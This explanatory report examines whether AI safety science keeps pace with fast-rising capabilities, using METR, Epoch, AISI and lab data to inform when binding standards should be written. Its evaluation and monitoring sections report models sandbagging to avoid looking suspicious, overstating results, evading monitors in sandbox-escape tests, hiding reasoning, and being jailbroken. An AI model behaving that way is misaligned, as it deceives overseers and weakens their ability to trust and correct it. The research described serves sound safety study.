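# Can AI safety science keep pace with AI capabilities, and when should binding safety standards be written?

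## What does it mean for safety science to keep pace, and why does it matter for standards?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier a year ago may no longer be there. A general-purpose model can write software, answer scientific questions or operate a computer, whereas older systems did a single job, such as ranking search results. AI safety science is the knowledge and methods researchers use to measure, explain and reduce the dangers of AI systems. Some of these dangers come from misuse, such as a criminal using a model to help with a cyberattack. Others come from malfunction, ranging from invented facts to systems that operate outside anyone's control. Several governments have started to turn parts of safety science into legal duties for AI developers. How early they can sensibly do so, and in how much detail, depends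 on whether the science keeps up with the models.

The field has five main branches, which overlap in practice:

- Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do.
- Alignment is the effort to make a model use its abilities in line with human intentions and values.
- Interpretability research looks inside a model to find out why it produced a given output.
- Monitoring tracks how a model behaves, and how people use it, while it is running.
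- Safeguards are protective measures, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of this work. Governments initiated the review after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 experts contributed. They judged that current techniques for managing AI risks are improving but insufficient, and recommended no particular policy.

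### The steps of a risk-management standard

A risk-management standard is a written specification of how a developer must identify, assess, reduce and monitor risks. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It first identifies the danger through threat modelling, which means working out who might attempt such an attack, where they would get stuck, and whether a model could help them past that point. To analyse the danger, it tests the model's knowledge of laboratory work and asks specialists to try to get harmful help from it, which is called red-teaming. It then compares the results with a risk threshold it set beforehand, such as a requirement that the model give novices no meaningful help. If the model exceeds the threshold, the developer reduces the risk with filters, restrictions on who may use the model, and tighter security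 against theft. After release, it monitors use, records incidents and repeats the process when something changes.

Several developers reached the judging step in 2025 without a clear result. Bengio and colleagues report that the developers' tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop such weapons, so the developers released the models with extra safeguards as a precaution. A standard that required safeguards only after proof of danger would have let them release the models without any. Cases like this are much of what makes a standard hard to draft, because it has to state what a developer must do when test results are inconclusive.

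Many companies already publish their own rules in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangers a developer tests for and what it does about them. Twelve companies issued or updated one in 2025. The frameworks rely heavily on if-then rules, which are requirements set in advance that apply once a model reaches a stated capability. Some also call for a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The frameworks typically set no numerical limit on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. There is also no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

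### How a standard becomes binding

The law requires developers to meet a binding standard, whereas a company can rewrite its own framework. The law can impose such a standard in several ways.

The most direct way to make a safety standard binding is for a legislature to write the requirement into a statute. California did this with SB 53, which sets transparency duties covering safety frameworks and incident reports. Alternatively, a statute can set a broad duty while a technical body supplies the detail in a separate document, and the law accepts following that document as proof of compliance. In the European Union, such a document is called a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to have met the duty. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a looser arrangement. Companies sign it voluntarily, and it guides them in complying with the AI Act, the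 EU's main law on AI.

A government can also make passing the standard a condition of public release. Something close to this happened in the United States in the summer of 2026. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for a limited preview while the model's capabilities were under assessment. The public launch followed on July 9. That was a request about one model, but a standing rule would have to name the tests and the pass mark in advance.

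How a standard becomes binding affects who can correct its mistakes. Only the legislature can amend a statute, but a technical body can revise its own document while the legal duty stays in force.

### Science lag and practice lag

Protection against a dangerous capability comes after two delays. The science lag is the time from when the capability appears until a sound method exists for measuring or reducing it. The practice lag is the time developers then take to start using that method. Safety science keeps pace if the two lags together are short enough for protection to arrive before serious harm, and if they do not grow as models improve.

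Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that is a small example of safety science lagging behind AI capabilities. Researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Developers required by law to run those benchmarks would not have found the fault. Finding it requires a better test, which only research can produce, and that research needs money, time and access to models.

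In a practice lag, a workable method exists but companies don't use it, so a legal duty with audits and penalties can change their behaviour without any new discovery. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies, which found that fulfilment varied from one measure to the next. Of 375 specialised AI tools for biology that researchers surveyed, only 3% had any safeguards, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications*, a think tank's briefing on the review. But not every tool in the survey is dangerous, and safeguards that hold may not exist yet for tools that anyone can download and alter, which would be a science lag.

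Confusing the science lag with the practice lag leads to bad policy. A government that mistakes a science lag for a practice lag will mandate a test that does not work, and companies that pass it will receive certificates that give false reassurance. A government that makes the opposite mistake will fund research while known protections go unused. Binding standards mainly shorten the practice lag. They can also shorten the science lag indirectly, by making developers disclose incidents and test results that they would otherwise keep private.

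How much delay is tolerable depends on how quickly models improve. One common measure of their capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Bengio and colleagues report an estimate that the horizon for software tasks, at 80% success, had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, after a two-year lag the newest models would handle tasks about eleven times as long as those handled by the models that prompted the research. If the doubling time were half as long, the increase over the same two years would be more than a hundredfold, so safety researchers could fall further behind even without slowing down.

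### The evidence dilemma and the Collingridge dilemma

For policymakers, the science lag creates what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of scientists, described the same problem in its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, saying that governments need evidence to regulate AI well but that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. The panel also warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of capabilities. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, added that capabilities are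 outrunning both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Because Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, the two bodies' agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had no leader in common.

The problem is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that society can easily steer a technology in its early stages, but does not yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. He added that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). A technology's effects show only once people use it widely, and by then companies, customers and workers rely on it and resist change.

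The two dilemmas describe the same problem with acting early but different problems with waiting. For Collingridge, the technology becomes hard to change. In the evidence dilemma, harm may occur during the wait. The evidence dilemma also raises the worry that a bad rule can become as hard to remove as a bad technology. Frontier AI can raise both problems with waiting at once. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them, whatever researchers later find.

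Collingridge thought control was still possible. He suggested keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out wrong, but Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. Control has also worked better since 1980 than the starkest form of the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, points to decades of success in limiting pollution and other hazards. Regulators often succeeded because a new technology did its damage through a familiar mechanism. For example, a new engine still emits pollutants whose chemistry scientists know. The article finds control harder where the causal mechanism is itself new, where the risk depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is a broad and loosely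 defined set of capabilities.

General-purpose AI fits the last description well, and a model's ability to behave differently when it detects a test is a new mechanism. But some AI dangers still involve familiar steps. Someone who plans a biological attack with a model's help needs physical materials, and governments know how to control their sale. How far safety science lags is therefore likely to vary a good deal from one danger to another.

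### The rapid and gradual scenarios

Whether either lag proves harmful depends on how fast capabilities grow from here. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four paths they consider plausible. Bengio and colleagues adopted these paths.

| Path | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
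|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that handle structured work on a computer but lack robust abilities to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many professional tasks that might take a person a month | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
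| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, and pursue and revise broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

In the gradual scenario, which includes the first two paths, capabilities improve in steps, slowly enough for testing and rules to adjust between them. In the rapid scenario, which includes the fourth path, capabilities keep accelerating and AI does much of the work of building its successors. The third path, steady exponential growth, could fit either scenario, depending on whether regulators can update a test every few months or need five years.

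*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, similarly distinguishes between AI progress that has slowed, continued or taken off, and does not estimate how likely each is. It reports that by February 2026 leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours with around 50% success, so very capable systems would remain in use even if progress stopped immediately. Two of its five scenarios assume slower progress. In one, security measures contain most harms. In the other, highly capable open models spread widely and many harms are hard to contain. A slowdown gives researchers and regulators more time, but it does not ensure that anyone adopts the protections they devise.

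Speed also affects the content of a rule. Some current rules assign duties based on the computing power used to train a model. Developers have since made large gains by letting models compute for longer while they answer, which a training threshold does not account for. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. In the gradual scenario, a legislature can notice such an error and amend the law before much harm follows. In the rapid scenario, each month without a rule exposes the public to more powerful models, yet the tests that drafters could prescribe come from work on models that developers have already replaced. The Government Office for Science expects evaluation to become harder as systems improve.

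Developers face the same difficulty in their own rules. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described safety levels up to the third but left the fourth and above undefined, although those levels would apply to its most dangerous models. Faster progress in capabilities makes a standard more urgent, but it also means people know less about what the standard should contain.

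## How fast are AI capabilities advancing, and is the pace itself rising?

General capability has no unit, so researchers use tests to estimate how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons, and the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Both measures began to rise faster in 2024. Progress may have sped up again since late 2025, this time partly because AI does some of the research. The evidence for this second speedup is recent, and much of it comes from what AI companies report about themselves.

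### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the nonprofit calculates its figures. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that works through many steps on its own, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can take this form:

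p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most office work, because each is self-contained and a computer can score the result. METR has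 found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

METR's January account of its current task suite (2026) put the original doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The newest figure is about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. At that rate, task length would grow 64-fold in two years. The four-month figure describes METR's plot before an update on November 20, 2026, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. After the update, METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities.

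Capabilities have become hardest to measure in the most advanced models, where policymakers most need measurements. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the time horizon would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In June METR (2026) reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR chose to handle the data. The full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that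 these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

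A steady doubling time doesn't imply steady progress, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons may have doubled quickly in some periods because longer tasks were only slightly harder, not because research sped up.

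### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines at least four benchmark scores per model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. According to the website Globaia, the method estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models that took several of them, which lets it compare models that took different tests. Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

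Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November 2026, up from the previous high of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The table compares that score with four earlier records and shows the annual rate of increase between them.

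| Model | Released | Score | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 27 |

The last rate is nearly twice the others. It covers only five months, and ending on a record biases it upward. Epoch also recalculates the whole index as it adds models, so older scores can shift by a few points. But the top of the 90% range for Claude Fable 5 was only 165.8, and a rise from there to 174 would still be about 20 points a year. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, from a different company, roughly tied the record within days. The frontier was above its trend in late 2026, but one such interval isn't enough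 to tell a lasting change of pace from a one-off jump.

The evidence for an earlier acceleration is stronger because that acceleration has lasted longer. Epoch AI finds that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. Epoch notes that both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). AI agents did little research at the time, so progress can speed up without AI improving itself.

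*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection to all such comparisons, arguing that claims about acceleration need a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability has that property. Stretching the upper part of Epoch's scale could make steady progress appear to accelerate, and compressing it could make the same progress appear to slow. The objection applies far more to the claim that progress is twice as fast than to the claim that models are better than last year's, which nearly every test supports.

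### How quickly models exhaust a hard test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether frontier models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network, in 3 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

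AISI had meanwhile started building harder networks. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of them, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public in July, never succeeded. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

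The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed, which shows that the test distinguished one generation of models from the next before it stopped being informative. AISI now needs another test, because a score of 12 out of 12 doesn't show how much further a model could go.

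*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared the same two OpenAI generations on finding unknown flaws in real systems. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top difficulty tier. These are large gains within a few months, but much smaller than the change from no successes to a perfect record on AISI's network. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber capability had already fallen from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to the technology site gentic.news.

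Claude Mythos Preview shows that a capability can improve unevenly. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A single index score would hide this difference by averaging the two skills, and defenders preparing for attacks need to know which one improved.

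### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure, from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models and depends heavily on what counts as leading. The Decoder reports an Anthropic statement from June that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. That sounds like far more automation at an earlier date, so the two figures can't measure the same thing.

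OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the sample changes over time. The comparison between March and October understates the gain if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid tasks on which agents fail.

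In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Google DeepMind released more models between the two accounts, so its position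 may have changed. The October account deserves more weight because it included measurements.

Research also requires new ideas, and Epoch AI tested whether models can produce them in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently invented and that neither model had seen. They could run thousands of dollars of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

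The test is demanding because Epoch chose a human success as the comparison, and most human attempts at a new method presumably fail too. It also covers only one problem. But other evidence points the same way. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents do training research without internet access, and none produced a fundamentally new method, although stronger models chose and ran their experiments much better. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, a form of safety research, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

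### Whether automation has raised the speed of progress

AI can take over a large share of research work without speeding up progress if another step holds everything up. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes this point about coding. If researchers spend half their time coding and half on work that AI can't speed up, instant coding would at most double their output. Waiting for experiments to finish, or for a limited supply of chips, can also limit the speedup.

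Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures clearly show that automation has risen, and Google DeepMind accepts that AI writes most of its production code. There is less evidence on how fast capabilities are advancing. Most of it comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

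Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR does not readily accept such claims, however. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration.

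Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but says unreleased models make this hard to sustain. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the data quite well. Safety researchers can catch up after a single jump, but if growth stays faster, they fall further behind each month unless they speed up too.

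Anthropic's frontier safety framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than more computing power. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, although she had not seen the unredacted report.

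In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) disputes forecasts based on such trends by comparing them with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Much of the gap in length is to be expected given METR's warning about messy tasks. The slow growth challenges the forecasts more seriously, because it suggests that benchmark gains were not fully carrying over into research.

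The evidence shows that automation has risen steeply across the leading companies and that progress has probably sped up at Anthropic. It does not yet show that AI has sped up the whole field, and Google DeepMind's October measurements are evidence against this. It is also unclear whether an acceleration would sustain itself. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but computing power could still become the limit later.

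## How fast is the science of safety advancing?

Safety researchers have no measure of progress equivalent to the time horizon. A capability test has right answers, so a higher score means a model is better at the test. Safety is the absence of harm, including in situations nobody has thought to test. A rise in recorded faults can mean either that models got worse or that researchers got better at finding faults. The branches of the field also use different measures that can't be converted into one another. People who attack safeguards count the hours they need to break them, while people who build monitors measure the share of bad actions the monitors catch.

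Safety science can also lose earlier gains. A method for overseeing models relies on some property of those models, such as reasoning in plain English, and stops working if later models lose that property. Recent evidence shows that safeguards are improving but monitoring is getting harder, so each branch of safety science needs a separate assessment.

### Evaluation

Evaluators can measure many dangerous skills well when a computer can check the result, as AISI does with its simulated networks. They are much worse at finding dangers nobody has anticipated and at predicting how a model will behave in ordinary use. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks, typically with fixed prompts. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. In 79%, the main or only measure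 was a pass/fail rate, which doesn't show how much harm a failure could do. A better score may not mean less harm either. For example, halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm from toxic replies.

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives several examples. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a user's wishes and a grader's as a test, and submitted the code the user would prefer. In a case that Anthropic documented, Claude Mythos obtained the answers to a task without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These are selected examples, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

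A model may do well on a safety test because it is safe or because it is faking safe behavior, and evaluators often can't tell which. This is less of a problem for capability tests because, although a model can hide its skills, it can't fake ones it lacks.

### Monitoring

Many models reason in writing before they act, and this chain of thought often reveals what they intend to do. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this a unique opportunity for AI safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warned that it might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that frontier models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide a plan.

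By December, however, models were increasingly solving hard problems without visible reasoning and could better control what their reasoning showed when asked to, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain them. Recent models were more likely than earlier ones to evade a monitor that had access only to their actions. Because the models were told to escape, the result shows what they can do but is little evidence of what they would try unprompted.

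AISI had expected some of this. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to set out how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. In December, the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

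OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The paper examines two proxies for monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing anything down, and how well it controls what it does write. Models got better at solving problems without writing as the underlying model got better at predicting text, and with some changes to its architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over what they write. These causes will be hard to reverse. Better text prediction, for example, is a central aim of early training, so developers can hardly avoid it without giving up capability.

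Both stand-ins are imperfect. A model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down, so monitors can keep catching problems even as it becomes less certain that they will. But AISI says no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

### Training

Developers can improve a model's behaviour through training, and the improvement can spread beyond the situations they train on. OpenAI added a small amount of data to a model's ordinary training to exercise traits such as concern for human welfare. The model became more truthful and more open to correction. It also did better on dozens of separate tests, including tests of deception and of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Such results don't show whether the model acquired better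 aims or learned what its graders like.

Højmark and colleagues devised a way to tell the difference. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. A reward-seeking model does what it believes the grader rewards, whereas an aligned model does what its developers intend. The two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers changed what the model believed:

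1. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. One set of documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set implied the reverse.
2. They gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.
3. They compared how often each copy broke the promise. A large gap means that beliefs about the grader drive the behaviour.

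The researchers trained the beliefs in because a capable model might disbelieve a statement in its prompt, or recognise it as a test.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. The tendency to do what the model believed the grader rewarded also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied.

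It is uncertain how far this extends to other models. The versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a released model receives. In early December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, reported that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an openly documented model. That was one person's course project, and Olmo's reinforcement learning may differ too much from o3's for the comparison to be conclusive.

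Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines why the tendency grows. In it, Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. They predict that, with computing power fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards is reinforced in every kind of task, whereas a habit that earns reward in only one kind is reinforced only there. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward came to dominate even when it was rare at the start, provided that training was diverse enough.

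The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on more varied cases. If the prediction holds, this could strengthen reward-seeking, and a standard that required varied safety training could raise test scores while making the underlying problem worse.

### Interpretability and safeguards

Interpretability can sometimes recover what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence of reasoning about graders that appears only in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. But in *We have no science of safe AI*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations judges interpretability useful yet still too limited to give strong assurance against harm from advanced AI. It says the same of capability evaluations and training from human feedback.

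Safeguards show the clearest measured gain. The time AISI's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, or about 40-fold, according to figures the UK government published in December 2025. Every system they tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Several hours of expert work will deter a casual user but not an organised group, and many others can use a jailbreak that one person finds until the developer blocks it. The gain also does little to secure models that anyone can download and alter.

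### Risk-management steps without an agreed method

A standard has to turn these partial methods into a procedure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists what remains unsettled in that procedure, from planning to mitigation. It distinguishes a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, and poor implementation of methods that people already agree on. A lack of consensus creates a science lag, while poor implementation is a practice lag.

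They list ten open problems in planning, the stage where an organisation sets its scope, objectives and criteria. They class five as poor implementation, five as conflicts with established practice, and none as a lack of scientific consensus. Planning consists largely of choices, so research alone won't settle it. But some of the methods are also immature. Developers have no well-tested way to anticipate how people will misuse a general-purpose model, and most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

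Setting a limit on risk is one of the unsolved planning problems. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Each limit specifies a harm, a probability and a unit of exposure. AI developers usually define their thresholds by capability instead, such as the ability to give novices meaningful help with a weapon.

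Two models with the same capability fall at the same threshold, but they pose very different risks if one company offers its model only to vetted laboratories and the other publishes its model's weights. To turn the threshold into a limit on harm, a developer would also have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed without the model, and how many more would succeed with it.

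Many developers instead ask how much risk a model adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can let total risk grow unnoticed. If each new model carries 10% more risk than the last, and developers accept each increase as small, the risk after ten releases is 2.6 times the starting level.

Estimating a probability is harder still. Yu and colleagues propose a first correction to raw test scores, which weights a model's failures by how often people make such requests in real conversations:

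frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm, and such requests made up 0.05% of real conversations, so the formula gives 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 11 unrefused requests per million conversations. For sexual content, the model refused 84.8% of test requests, and such requests made up 5.93% of real conversations, which gives 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 9,000 per million. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The model's failure rate is about seven times as high for sexual content as for self-harm, but the exposure is about 800 times as high.

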